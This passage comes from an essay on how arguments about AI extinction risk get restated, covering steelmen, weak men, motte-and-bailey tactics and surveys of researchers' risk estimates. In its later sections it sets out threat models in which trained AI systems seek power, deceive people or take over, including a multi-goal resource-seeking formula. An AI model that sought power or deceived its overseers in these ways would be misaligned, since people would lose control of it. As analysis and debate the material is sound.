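Some people who are worried about AI do argue that even a small chance of catastrophe is too high. Yoshua Bengio, one of the researchers who developed modern AI, said of disasters like extinction that "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen, it's not acceptable," according to Fortune (2025). The "even if" is a concession to people who think the risk is low, and 1% isn't his own estimate. He also predicted that major risks could appear within five to ten years. A restatement that drops "even if" would make him sound fairly relaxed about the risk.

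Ozy Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* (2026), comes nearer to holding the 1% view. Brennan doesn't believe there is a 10% chance of extinction in the next ten years, and would guess "maybe 1%" if forced to pick a number. Brennan thinks even this is enough to justify heavy regulation, including a law many would call extreme, which would ban deploying advanced AI that nobody can verify is aligned.

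Brennan's title refers to the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite bliss outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Some people have similarly argued that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving humanity's long future would matter more than anything else. Brennan rejects that argument on the blog Thing of Things because nobody can reason sensibly about chances that small. You would have to consider absurd possibilities, such as extinction being good because it would let blissfully happy crabs evolve. But people reason about chances of around 1% all the time, such as the chance that someone has red hair.

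Brennan had also been asking people in AI safety how likely they thought extinction was within a decade. They gave figures like 10%, 20% and 50%, and occasionally 99%. None said the chance was minuscule but the stakes made up for it.

Yudkowsky, who thinks the risk is enormous, refuses to use the tiny-chance argument. He has written that he would "disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He reasons that if something has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, there should be something else with a larger chance to worry about first. He also thinks the argument is bad manners, because saying that the probability can be as small as you like ends the discussion of how large it is. He has said that he would usually drop a one-off chance of 0.1% from his calculations, but that 10% is much too high to drop from a major strategic decision.

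Yudkowsky's favourite example is from the history of the atomic bomb. Leo Szilard had realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and wanted the physicist Enrico Fermi to take this seriously. Fermi called it a remote possibility, and when Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote," he said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it. This was the small-chance argument, but Yudkowsky thinks the real mistake was Fermi's estimate, because nothing in the physics of the day made a chain reaction that unlikely. He suspects that if Fermi had seen Rabi's answer coming, he would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand.

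A sceptic can end the supposedly strongest version of the argument, that even a 1% risk is too much, by saying the risk is 0.01%. The concerned person then has no reply unless she can explain why he is wrong about AI, and if she can, she didn't need to retreat to 1%. The retreat helps mainly with people who already accept 1% and haven't thought about what follows from it. There may be many of them, so the argument is still worth having.

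The argument also needs some evidence for the 1%, since anyone can think of a disaster and claim it is at least that likely. Brennan's evidence is that people who build AI say it might kill everyone, while people who build electric aeroplanes don't say that about their work. A sceptic can answer that AI developers may be mistaken about their own technology, and the two sides can then debate that. Another complaint is that there are too many dangers to chase every one with a 1% chance. But twenty independent 1% chances of extinction would combine to about 18%, so anyone who believed in that many shouldn't feel relaxed about them.

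People also confuse a tiny chance of disaster with a tiny chance of preventing it. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that a high risk doesn't settle whether your own effort is worthwhile. Suppose God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should keep your wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't fix the coin. Philosophers call this kind of offer a Pascal's mugging. Thornley thinks people's chances of helping with AI are high enough that trying to help isn't one.

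Someone in AI safety who commented on Brennan's post used the same distinction to steelman the sceptics, arguing that the risk may be large but a typical person's influence on it is extremely small. That is a better argument against changing careers than "the risk is tiny." But it is a weak argument against regulation, since a government with several AI companies in its territory has much more influence than a typical person. It also concedes that the danger may be real, which a sceptic who thinks it is imaginary would deny.

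### Stronger according to whom

Tom and Petra can disagree about which argument is stronger even if neither makes a logical mistake. Suppose Tom goes back to Petra's second step, that the system will have goals that conflict with our survival. She believes this because nobody can check the system's goals. Tom replaces her reason with instrumental convergence, the argument that most goals would give a system reason to seek resources. He finds that more convincing and raises the step from 60% to 80%, which brings his total from 13% to 17%. Petra already believed the step, so she stays at 95%. A sceptic who thinks that training gives these systems modest aims with natural stopping points might give the step 10% with either reason.

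So Tom's version is stronger for Tom, which may be all he means by "stronger". Smith suggested describing a steelman as the argument you agree with most, because nobody is a perfect judge of which argument is best and reasonable people often disagree about it.

Smith's wording is more honest than "the strongest version," but it doesn't help Tom find out whether he is right. For that he needs other people's judgments. He could give some readers Petra's reason and others his own, with the same conclusion, and ask each reader how likely the conclusion is. If his version shifts the opinions of several people who started with different views further than hers does, he has decent evidence that it is better. If it does so only for people like him, he has translated the argument into terms that suit them, which is also useful but isn't the same as making it stronger.

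A restater who has drafted several versions and kept the best one should be especially suspicious of it. Thing of Things describes a similar problem with choosing between plans. Any estimate of how good a plan is contains errors, and the plan that looks best was probably overestimated more than the others. Likewise, the most convincing draft may be the one with the flaw the restater is worst at seeing. He should show it to someone who knows the subject and rejects the conclusion, because that person has the most reason to look for the flaw.

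### Can it be wrong to improve a bad argument?

Aikin and Casey, who named the weak man and the hollow man, describe the iron man in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). Someone who uses it replaces a speaker's indefensible argument with a more defensible one, often for the benefit of an audience. The Non Sequitur's *OSSA Day 3*, a report on their conference talk, describes it as making other people's views better than they are.

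They are not against strengthening an opponent's argument in general. They write that truth is more likely to come out when the arguments on both sides are good, so "the most intellectually robust opponent is the best," and if you can't find one you should build one. Strengthening an argument can also help people who have a real grievance but little practice in arguing. When a philosophy teacher turns a student's vague objection into an interesting one, the student sees how to do better next time. But the student may also learn that he can leave the work to the teacher.

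Aikin and Casey's most useful example comes from American politics. In an interview, the reporter Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to raising taxes fitted with Reagan's record of raising them. Cantor wrongly denied that Reagan had ever done so. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that taxes were lower overall after Reagan's presidency, and accused Stahl of dishonesty. The blogger's claim was much easier to defend than Cantor's, but Stahl hadn't disputed it. Aikin and Casey conclude, "By iron-manning Cantor, one straw-mans Stahl."

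This can easily happen in the AI risk debate. Suppose an executive says on television that no AI model has ever deceived anyone in a test, and a reporter lists several tests in which models did. A supporter then says the executive was making the sensible point that no model has yet caused a disaster by deceiving people. The reporter seems to have missed the point, and the executive never has to admit a mistake. Similarly, if a campaigner said that every AI researcher expects extinction, her supporters could say she meant that many of them are worried.

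Aikin and Casey say that an iron man is a fallacy in roughly four situations:

- The rebuilt argument clearly isn't likely to be relevant or to succeed.
- Improving and answering it will take more time than people have, and there are more important things to discuss.
- Answering this speaker will encourage more bad arguments.
- The improvement makes earlier critics look as if they attacked a straw man.

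*Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) treats the difference between proper and improper uses of iron-manning as a guide to the limits of open-mindedness. This seems right about people who post abuse in comment threads. It is less helpful with AI risk, because the first two conditions for declining to improve an argument depend on what someone already believes. These are that improvement is unlikely to succeed and that there are more important things to discuss. A sceptic who finds the idea of AI catastrophe ridiculous will think both are met, and a concerned person will think the same about claims that AI progress is about to stop. Each could use these conditions to excuse never looking for the other side's best argument.

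The usual reply is that anyone who wants the truth needs the best argument, whoever made it. Davis defended a similar position against Bensinger. Aikin and Casey agree with much of this, so the disagreement is mostly about cases where the truth of the conclusion isn't the only thing at issue, such as when people need to judge a particular speaker's own argument. If the executive is asking to be trusted with a dangerous system, his mistake about the tests is relevant, and somebody else's better argument doesn't make him more trustworthy.

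The fourth situation is the easiest for a restater to avoid. The blogger could have written, "Cantor was wrong and Stahl was right. But taxes did fall overall under Reagan, and I think that matters more." This includes the whole better argument and treats Stahl fairly. James Freeman, who commented on the talk, largely agreed with Aikin and Casey's thesis but, according to their summary, thought "the examples stink." The Cantor example still seems sound, because the better argument caused harm only when the blogger used it to say that Stahl had been wrong.

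### Whose argument it is

If a restater has strengthened an argument and nobody holds the result, he should present it as his own. Tom could write:

> Petra thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and gives each of her four steps a 95% chance. I give each of them 60%, so I don't accept her conclusion. The most I can get from her premises is a risk of about 13%, which she thinks is far too low. My estimate would justify outside safety tests, but not the halt she wants.

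Readers can see from this which of the three changes Tom made, and undo it if they disagree with him. They also learn what happened to Petra's demand, which they might not work out for themselves.

Tom may not believe the strengthened version either. A sceptic who has built the best case for concern he can and still rejects it should say so and explain why. The argument is still his, because he chose the premises and is responsible for any weakness in them.

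Before he says that nobody holds the restated argument, he should check whether anyone has argued for it. If someone has, he should quote that person instead of using his own version. If Petra reads his paragraph and prefers his figures to hers, he can attribute them to her from that date, provided she can also say which of her four steps she has changed her mind about.

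## Checking the restatement against what most believers hold

Tom's "at least a 10% risk of extinction" describes Petra's view poorly, since she puts the risk at 81%, but it fits AI researchers much better, because about half of them give a 10% or higher chance to a disaster of roughly that kind. Whether a restatement is typical of what believers hold therefore depends on whose beliefs the writer counts, and people who write about "the doomers" or "the sceptics" seldom say whom they mean.

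### Whom to count

A writer could count prominent authors, researchers, campaign members or the general public as the believers. Prominent authors supply the arguments that others repeat, but they are few, and some became prominent by saying something unusual. Researchers know the technology, and pollsters can find them through their papers, but most of them work on something else, and some may never have estimated the chance of extinction until a pollster asked. Campaign members act on their beliefs, which matters to a politician who has to deal with them, but they are hard to sample because nobody has a full list of them. Members of the public vote, but many have never heard the arguments.

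In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that they want to engage with people who say their company's work will destroy the world, but that "no single text" unifies the AI safety community. Sceptics of AI risk have even less of a shared canon. A critic of either side therefore has to pick particular writers, and should then write "Yudkowsky and Soares argue" rather than "the AI safety community believes."

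### What the surveys found

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. They think the sample contains too few staff from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues.

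The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the eight-week study, also has a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, and puts the same questions to members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports its April and May 2026 survey on when AGI would arrive. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the next round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June and asked about catastrophes.

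On public opinion, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports the American results of a Politico poll of 12,407 people in six countries. Both accounts are second-hand, and the second is in Russian, so they may not preserve the exact wording of the answers.

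*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes another survey, in which the organisers of a public event at Harvard about AI and existential risk asked people beforehand much the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. People who choose to attend such an event probably resemble a campaign's members more than a random sample would.

| Who answered | What they judged | Answers |
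|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" from future AI advances | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| FRI's experts, May–June 2026 | AI directly kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Harvard audience, before the event | As for the researchers, with a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" | Median between 40% and 60%, mean 50.5% |
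| American adults, October 2025 | AI destroys humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| American adults, September 2026 | AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant risk, 26% moderate, 15% very small, 7% none |

The table lists 10% twice, but for different events. The researchers estimated the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of power, with no deadline. FRI's experts estimated the risk of a disaster that most of humanity could survive, assuming that AI matches or surpasses the best humans within a few years. A writer who says "experts put the risk at 10%" should specify which of these risks they mean.

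The researchers' 10% figure also includes people who aren't concerned. Portfolio reports that, of 1,489 researchers who answered one of three versions of the question, 51% said at least 10% and 26% said at least 25%. If a concerned researcher is someone who says 10% or more, about half of the concerned researchers say at least 25%, so their median is about 25%. The concerned group in FRI's eight-week study also started at about 25%. If the cut-off is 25%, only about a quarter of researchers are concerned, and their median is higher. The writer has to choose a cut-off and state it.

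A small change in opinion can also move the median a lot, because people answer such questions in round numbers. The median rose from 5% in the 2023 round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes, to 10% in 2024. If two researchers in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10% in 2024, the median would have been below 10%. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the same survey's quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A writer who reports only the median hides this disagreement.

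The public's answers are the hardest to compare. A researcher who thinks the risk is 10% would probably not call it "likely", so the public looks much more worried than researchers. Yet when FRI asked for the chance that AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the public said 35%, while experts said 62% and superforecasters 70%. AI destroying humanity would count as such an event, so many people who call it "somewhat likely" can't mean anything close to an even chance unless they expect it to happen after 2050.

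A journalist who wants one sentence on what "worried people" think would therefore get a different one from each group. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods. Concerned researchers would say something closer to "there is perhaps a one-in-four chance that AI ends in extinction or something as bad." Members of the public might say "it could well destroy us," without a number or a mechanism.

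### What a percentage leaves out

None of these figures shows why people are worried. A pollster could get the same probability from Nora and from someone who fears terrorists.

Researchers' reasons look more like Cal's restatement than like Nora's view. AI Impacts asked them how concerned they were about various scenarios over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 83% reported substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread. The figure was 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and about 70% for dangerous groups getting powerful tools, such as engineered viruses. It was 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario at the centre of Yudkowsky's argument.

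Extinction ranks even lower among researchers' worries when the question is open-ended. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, and alignment and control for another 4.0%.

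She treats this as a corrective to the headlines about extinction. It does correct any headline claiming that researchers think about little else, but it doesn't contradict the 10%. As Portfolio points out, someone can think an extreme risk is far from negligible and still worry more about other things day to day. I might fear a car crash more than a house fire and still insure the house. So one writer can say "AI researchers see a serious risk of extinction", another can say "extinction is hardly on AI researchers' minds", and both can cite a large survey.

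Specialists in AI risk are just as divided over what worries them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three areas out of 24 that most concerned them for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8%, and 23.5% picked the concentration of power. A restatement that names any one area as "the experts' main fear" will leave out most of the experts.

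To find the typical reason among concerned people, a pollster would have to ask respondents how probable they think disaster is, then ask everyone above the cut-off how they expect it to happen. If 26% of 1,000 researchers gave a probability of at least 25%, the second question would go to 260 people, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. The surveys above cover both probabilities and worries, but their published totals don't link the two.

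The percentage doesn't establish what people want either. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. About 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Even if everyone who wanted a slower pace was among the 51% who gave the disaster a chance of at least 10%, that leaves 17% of researchers who saw that much risk and still didn't want to slow down, assuming similar people answered both questions. That is at least a third of the concerned researchers. "People worried about AI want to slow it down" may be true of most of them, but not all.

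Forecasters also make different assumptions about what governments will do. A reader of Hanania's article suggested that some optimistic forecasts include a chance that governments ban or restrict AI. Such a forecaster isn't saying that AI is safe if nobody acts. The parenthesis in the Harvard question may have had a similar effect in the other direction.

Asking a chatbot doesn't get around these difficulties. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers run from 0% to 100%. Someone who asks ten chatbots instead of ten believers will therefore get roughly the same number each time. The researchers who ran the study think the models probably echo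 their training data, including published polls of experts.

### How far the best-known authors are from the middle

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects well-known people's estimates of AI risk. It gives over 95% for Yudkowsky, 50% for Karnofsky, 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, 20% for Bengio, 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, and less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field.

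Odds show these distances better than percentages do, because 1% and 0.01% look almost the same on a percentage scale although one is a hundred times the other. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The median researcher's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Yudkowsky's odds are at least 19 to 1, which is at least 171 times as high, and LeCun's are at most 1 to 9,999, which is at least 1,100 times lower. Even compared with the upper-quartile researcher, whose 25% is odds of 1 to 3, Yudkowsky's odds are at least 57 times as high. A restatement that matches either man's view therefore misrepresents nearly everyone between them.

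But famous people don't always hold extreme views. Hinton's estimate is close to the median researcher's, so a writer who treated it as typical would be about right.

The list leaves out the dates of these estimates and what each person was estimating, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that definitions of "doom" vary. Its figure for Yudkowsky is hard to reconcile with International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), which describes him as rejecting "a polite percentage." The same article reports Hinton saying in September 2026 that 10% *within a decade* seems not unreasonable, and that nobody knows how to estimate it. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." Because Christiano put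 this latest view in words, converting it back into his old 46% would be a guess.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) also reports numbers from current and former staff at AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50%, without a deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these numbers would be meaningless because they cover different periods and conditions.

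We don't know how typical they are of their colleagues. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the survey that could test this claim about the group includes too few of them. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former staff of the leading companies. But according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the interviewers themselves say the sample isn't representative. They approached people through their own contacts, and those who agreed mostly had something to say.

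Estimates of AI risk differ by employer even among people close to the subject. In *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, staff at Yudkowsky's institute gave much higher estimates than the others, as a commenter had predicted. So a claim about what "AI safety researchers think" may depend on how many people from one organisation answered the survey.

### Hawks and doves in 1972

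Critics misrepresent a position's typical holder when they soften the position, and also when they make it sound more extreme than it is. The psychologists Dawes, Singer and Lemons measured this exaggeration in 1972, during the Vietnam War. Econlib (2013) quotes a summary of their study from *Stereotype Accuracy*, by Clark McCauley.

They recruited students who supported the war (hawks) and students who opposed it (doves). Each group wrote statements that the typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that the typical dove would. A second group of hawks then agreed or disagreed with the hawk statements, and a second group of doves did the same with the dove statements. When judges rejected a statement, it was mostly for being too extreme:

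| Judges | Writers | Statements the judges rejected as too extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Hawks | Doves | 16 of 40 |
| Hawks | Hawks | 11 of 40 |
| Doves | Hawks | 9 of 40 |
| Doves | Doves | 8 of 40 |

The doves exaggerated how extreme the hawks were, while the hawks only slightly exaggerated how extreme the doves were. McCauley calls the doves' exaggeration significant but says the overall effect was "neither large nor consistent." The result is weaker than it looks because, if each statement counts as one observation, chance would produce a gap as large as 16 to 11 about one time in four.

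The second row is the most useful because it shows that hawks rejected more than a quarter of the statements that other hawks had written about the typical hawk. At that rate, 11 of the 16 rejections (out of 40) that count against the doves would probably have occurred anyway, so the doves' result would look much worse without this row. The row serves the same purpose as the relative criterion in Brand's study.

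Dawes and colleagues suggested that people may exaggerate because they find signs of moderation harder to take in, or because an extreme opponent's arguments have less force. A reader of the Econlib post suggested that the two sides may have different people in mind. Someone who calls himself a libertarian may be much milder than the people whom others call libertarians. The outsider may then be accurately describing a real group that the judges don't belong to.

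A steelman usually errs the other way and makes the view milder, much as the sceptics in FRI's eight-week study did when they summarised the concerned case. Both errors can occur in one text. "Doomers hate technology, but they have a point that we should test AI models" exaggerates in the first half and softens in the second. These errors may not show up if judges only rate their overall agreement, so it is better to ask them whether each sentence is too strong, too weak or about right, and to count the two kinds of complaint separately.

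### The weak man

A weak man is a real but unrepresentative holder of a position. A reader who suspects one needs a count of what the other holders believe, because checking the quotation won't show whether the person quoted is typical.

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that countries breaking an agreed limit on computing power should have their data centres destroyed by air strike. A critic of Yudkowsky may quote this. But a critic who writes that "people worried about AI want to bomb data centres" is attacking a weak man, because he presents Yudkowsky's view as typical of the group, whatever the merits of the proposal. In the AI Impacts survey, only 9% of researchers preferred even a "much slower" pace of development.

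Concerned people do the same to sceptics when they quote LeCun's tiny estimate as the sceptical view. The sceptics in FRI's study, whose estimates were far below the researchers' median, included people who thought a 1% risk was high.

A critic can also pick an unusually good holder, which is kinder than picking a bad one but no more representative. If he presents Christiano's careful reasoning as "what the doomers think," his readers will expect most people concerned about AI risk to reason like Christiano.

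People who refute weak men also mislead themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse* thinks that Yudkowsky's institute became too confident that AI safety is hard partly because it spent the late 2000s refuting optimists' bad arguments, when it should have been inventing better ones for them. The commenter advises ignoring bad arguments against an idea and not becoming more confident in the idea after refuting them. This advice doesn't help a politician who has to predict how voters will react to a law.

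### How a steelman can supply the modest claim

In a motte-and-bailey, someone advances a bold claim, defends a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has left. The names come from a type of medieval castle, where people preferred to live on the enclosed land, the bailey, and retreated to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term in a critique of postmodernism, and Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* explains it with the slogan "reality is socially constructed." The modest reading is that people see the world through their culture's categories, so one person calls a shade blue and another calls it green. The slogan sounds exciting because it can also suggest that there are no facts beyond the categories.

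One person can make a motte-and-bailey argument alone, but it works better with several. *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, from October 2025, quotes an account of "hedge drift," in which a careful author attaches caveats to a claim and other people drop them as they repeat it. The author keeps to the cautious version while the bold one spreads.

An opponent's steelman can start the same process. Suppose Petra tells a committee that AI will probably kill everyone and asks for a halt. A sceptic on the committee says nobody could know this. Petra's ally answers that even Tom, who rejects her argument, gets a 13% risk from it. The sceptic admits he can't rule out 13%. The ally then says that since everybody now agrees the danger is real, the committee should order the halt.

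On Tom's figures the halt wasn't justified, since it needed a risk of about 33%. Petra believes her number, Tom labelled his, and the ally may honestly think the difference is a detail, so nobody has to be lying. But the modest claim is particularly useful to the ally because it came from an opponent, and it now appears without Tom's statement about what it does and doesn't support.

The same tactic works equally well for sceptics. Suppose a sceptic says that AI will never be dangerous, and a generous critic restates this as "the evidence for catastrophe is uncertain, so governments should avoid expensive mistakes." The sceptic's allies can easily defend the restatement, then use that success to oppose a law that only requires companies to report accidents.

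The October 2025 post discusses two real cases. The first is the central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The post's author thinks some readers hesitate to accept this claim because they expect to have to accept Yudkowsky's whole way of thinking, or a huge and clumsy regulator, along with it. The second is the Superintelligence Statement, an open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Dean Ball objected that the statement was a prelude to giving global institutions a monopoly over the technology, and that it created a false appearance of consensus for this. The post's author wants much more than the modest claims, but calls these worries reasonable.

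One commenter defended blurring the two, within limits. In the commenter's example, a television advert says that a list of popular people think superintelligence shouldn't be built, and then that a rogue superintelligence might kill us all. The commenter wouldn't take up the audience's attention explaining that some people on the list reject the second claim, but wouldn't say that they accept it either. Viewers will probably conclude that they do, though, so the advert misrepresents what those people believe even though it contains no false sentence. Someone on the list who rejects the second claim has the same complaint as a person whose position was given a badly labelled steelman.

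The author recommends stating the bolder aim whenever you propose a simple statement, and credits Yudkowsky's institute with mostly doing so. For example, the institute openly says that countries should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. In turn, the author thinks people who agree with the simple statement but fear the rest should allow its supporters some slack. Another commenter thinks the manoeuvre would be harder if people had to write down their central claim, since it depends on changing that claim unnoticed. A restater can help by writing his own claim next to the holder's, as Tom did with Petra's.

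Critics can also make this accusation wrongly. About half of AI researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, while Yudkowsky says that everyone will die. The researchers never made the bold claim, and Yudkowsky hasn't retreated from it, but a critic who treats "the AI doomers" as one speaker can mistake their disagreement for a retreat from the bold claim to the modest one and back. To support the accusation, the critic needs to find one person who defended the modest claim when challenged and then returned to the bold one.

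## Restatements that people worried about AI rejected

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). In it he wrote about "doomerism" as though everyone he meant by it held the same view, and several people who recognised themselves in the description replied that he had got their view wrong. Amodei takes catastrophe seriously, as they do, and counts as concerned by the definition used here. He thinks AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields could be a year or two away, and he has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%.

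### Amodei's moderate version of pessimism

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes two opposite views on whether very capable AI would try to take over. One is that it can't happen, because companies train AI to do what people ask, and nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner turning to murder. He says in a footnote that this isn't a straw man because, as he understands it, Yann LeCun believes it. The other is that something in the training of powerful AI systems "will inevitably lead them to seek power or deceive humans." He says that many doomers believe this, but doesn't name one.

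In Amodei's account of their argument, companies train a model on a huge variety of tasks, and because power helps with nearly all of them, the model learns to seek power in general. It then treats the real world as one more task and takes power from us. Amodei replies that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often such clean stories turn out wrong, and that this one rests on several hidden assumptions. One is that a model must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal." Anthropic's researchers have found that models are messier than that and pick up humanlike characters from the text they learn from.

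Amodei then offers "a more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimists' position, which he believes. Models already behave strangely for many reasons. Some of this behaviour will persist, some will be destructive, and a capable enough system that combined the two could threaten everybody. A model might imitate the rebellious AIs in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to eliminate the other players. Amodei says nobody needs to claim that this will definitely happen, and he denies that misalignment is "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles."

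The people he seems to have had in mind are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. MIRI writes in *The Problem* that "human extinction is the default outcome" unless governments step in to halt development. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without an aggressive response from governments.

Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, answered Amodei in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a podcast episode hosted by Shapira. Speaking for himself, Stewart said, "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing." He put the overall chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60% to 90%, and the chance of disaster at above 90% if somebody built it tomorrow with current methods. Most of his optimism comes from the possibility that people won't build it.

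"Inevitable" can mean that catastrophe will happen whatever people do, or that it will happen once somebody builds superintelligence with present methods. Amodei uses the word both ways. When he calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, he must mean the first, because people have a reason to stop trying only if nobody can prevent the disaster. Stewart's reply shows that Stewart doesn't hold that view. When Amodei writes that training will inevitably produce power-seeking, he means the second, which is much closer to what MIRI says. Replacing "above 90%" with "certain" exaggerates the claim only slightly.

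The objection about a single goal is more technical. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long and partly favourable review, calls it a clear strawman and reproduces Yudkowsky's answer. Pessimists often talk about a superintelligence that wants only paperclips, but Yudkowsky says they do this because one goal makes the mechanics easier to explain. In his example, a system with several goals might score the future as

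2 × paperclips + 3 × staples + 1,000 × giant clocks.

If twice the resources let the system make twice as many of each thing it wants, its score doubles, as it would for a system that wanted only paperclips. Both have a reason to seek resources, so the number of goals doesn't matter.

Not every pessimist thought Amodei had made a strawman. One commenter pointed out that if an AI gradually loses interest in more of each thing it wants, but at different speeds, it will eventually spend nearly all its resources on whichever one it loses interest in most slowly. An AI with a hundred simple goals would then behave much as if it had one. The commenter thought Amodei was wrong only to call the single-minded pursuit of a goal a "hidden assumption," because pessimists argue for it at length.

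Amodei's other point was about how models pursue goals, which Yudkowsky's formula doesn't address. A reader who set out to "interpret/steelman" Amodei gave the example of a model trained to write software. It might understand that taking over the world would help it finish the job, but still just write the code, because training had shaped it to write code and not to maximise the chance that the code gets written. A critic replied that some such systems may be possible, but planning backwards from a goal is so effective that somebody else would build a stronger system that does it. The reader had said that the interpretation might not be what Amodei meant, and Amodei doesn't seem to have answered, so it's unclear whether he would endorse it.

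thezvi's main complaint about the moderate version was that it is too modest. It says that AI *could* get out of control, which thezvi considers obvious, while the pessimists say that it probably will. As with Tom's restatement of Petra, the lower risk supports milder policies. Amodei wants laws that make AI companies disclose what they find, with stronger rules to follow if the evidence gets worse. MIRI wants a halt.

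His new reasons also point to different remedies. If the danger is that a model picks up a bad character, companies can train it to have a good one and look inside it to check. Anthropic is trying to do this, and one critic found that convenient. The good character of today's models is less reassuring if the danger is that any sufficiently capable planner benefits from power.

Amodei's account of the pessimists fails the endorsement standard because the people it seems to describe reject its conclusion and dispute one of its premises. He exaggerates their claim and partly misreads their reasons. His own moderate version is easier to defend than theirs, partly because it claims less. It is also closer to the view of the typical concerned researcher, who gives a probability nearer 25% than 90%. But he never shows that anyone holds the version he rejects.

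Many people's views fall between the two. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose criticism thezvi recommends, puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 40%. He agrees that some people who think the risk is very high are sensationalists, but he makes the weak man complaint, objecting to treating the idea itself as "doomerism" because of them.

Like Stewart, Bensinger complained that Amodei had prevented people from checking his claims by not naming anyone. But Bensinger did something similar in the same exchange when he summarised the views that he thought had spread from Open Philanthropy and its allies into work on AI risk. When people objected, he explained that he had deliberately written his criticisms into the summary and hadn't tried to describe the views in a way that would make a supporter cheer. He apologised to anyone he had confused. So the summary wouldn't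 have passed the Ideological Turing Test that he recommends to others.

### What MIRI had said about human values

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, restated an argument that MIRI had made years before. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* he asked whether Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Bensinger should now consider alignment easier than they once did, because GPT-4 was fairly good at following instructions and keeping within moral limits.

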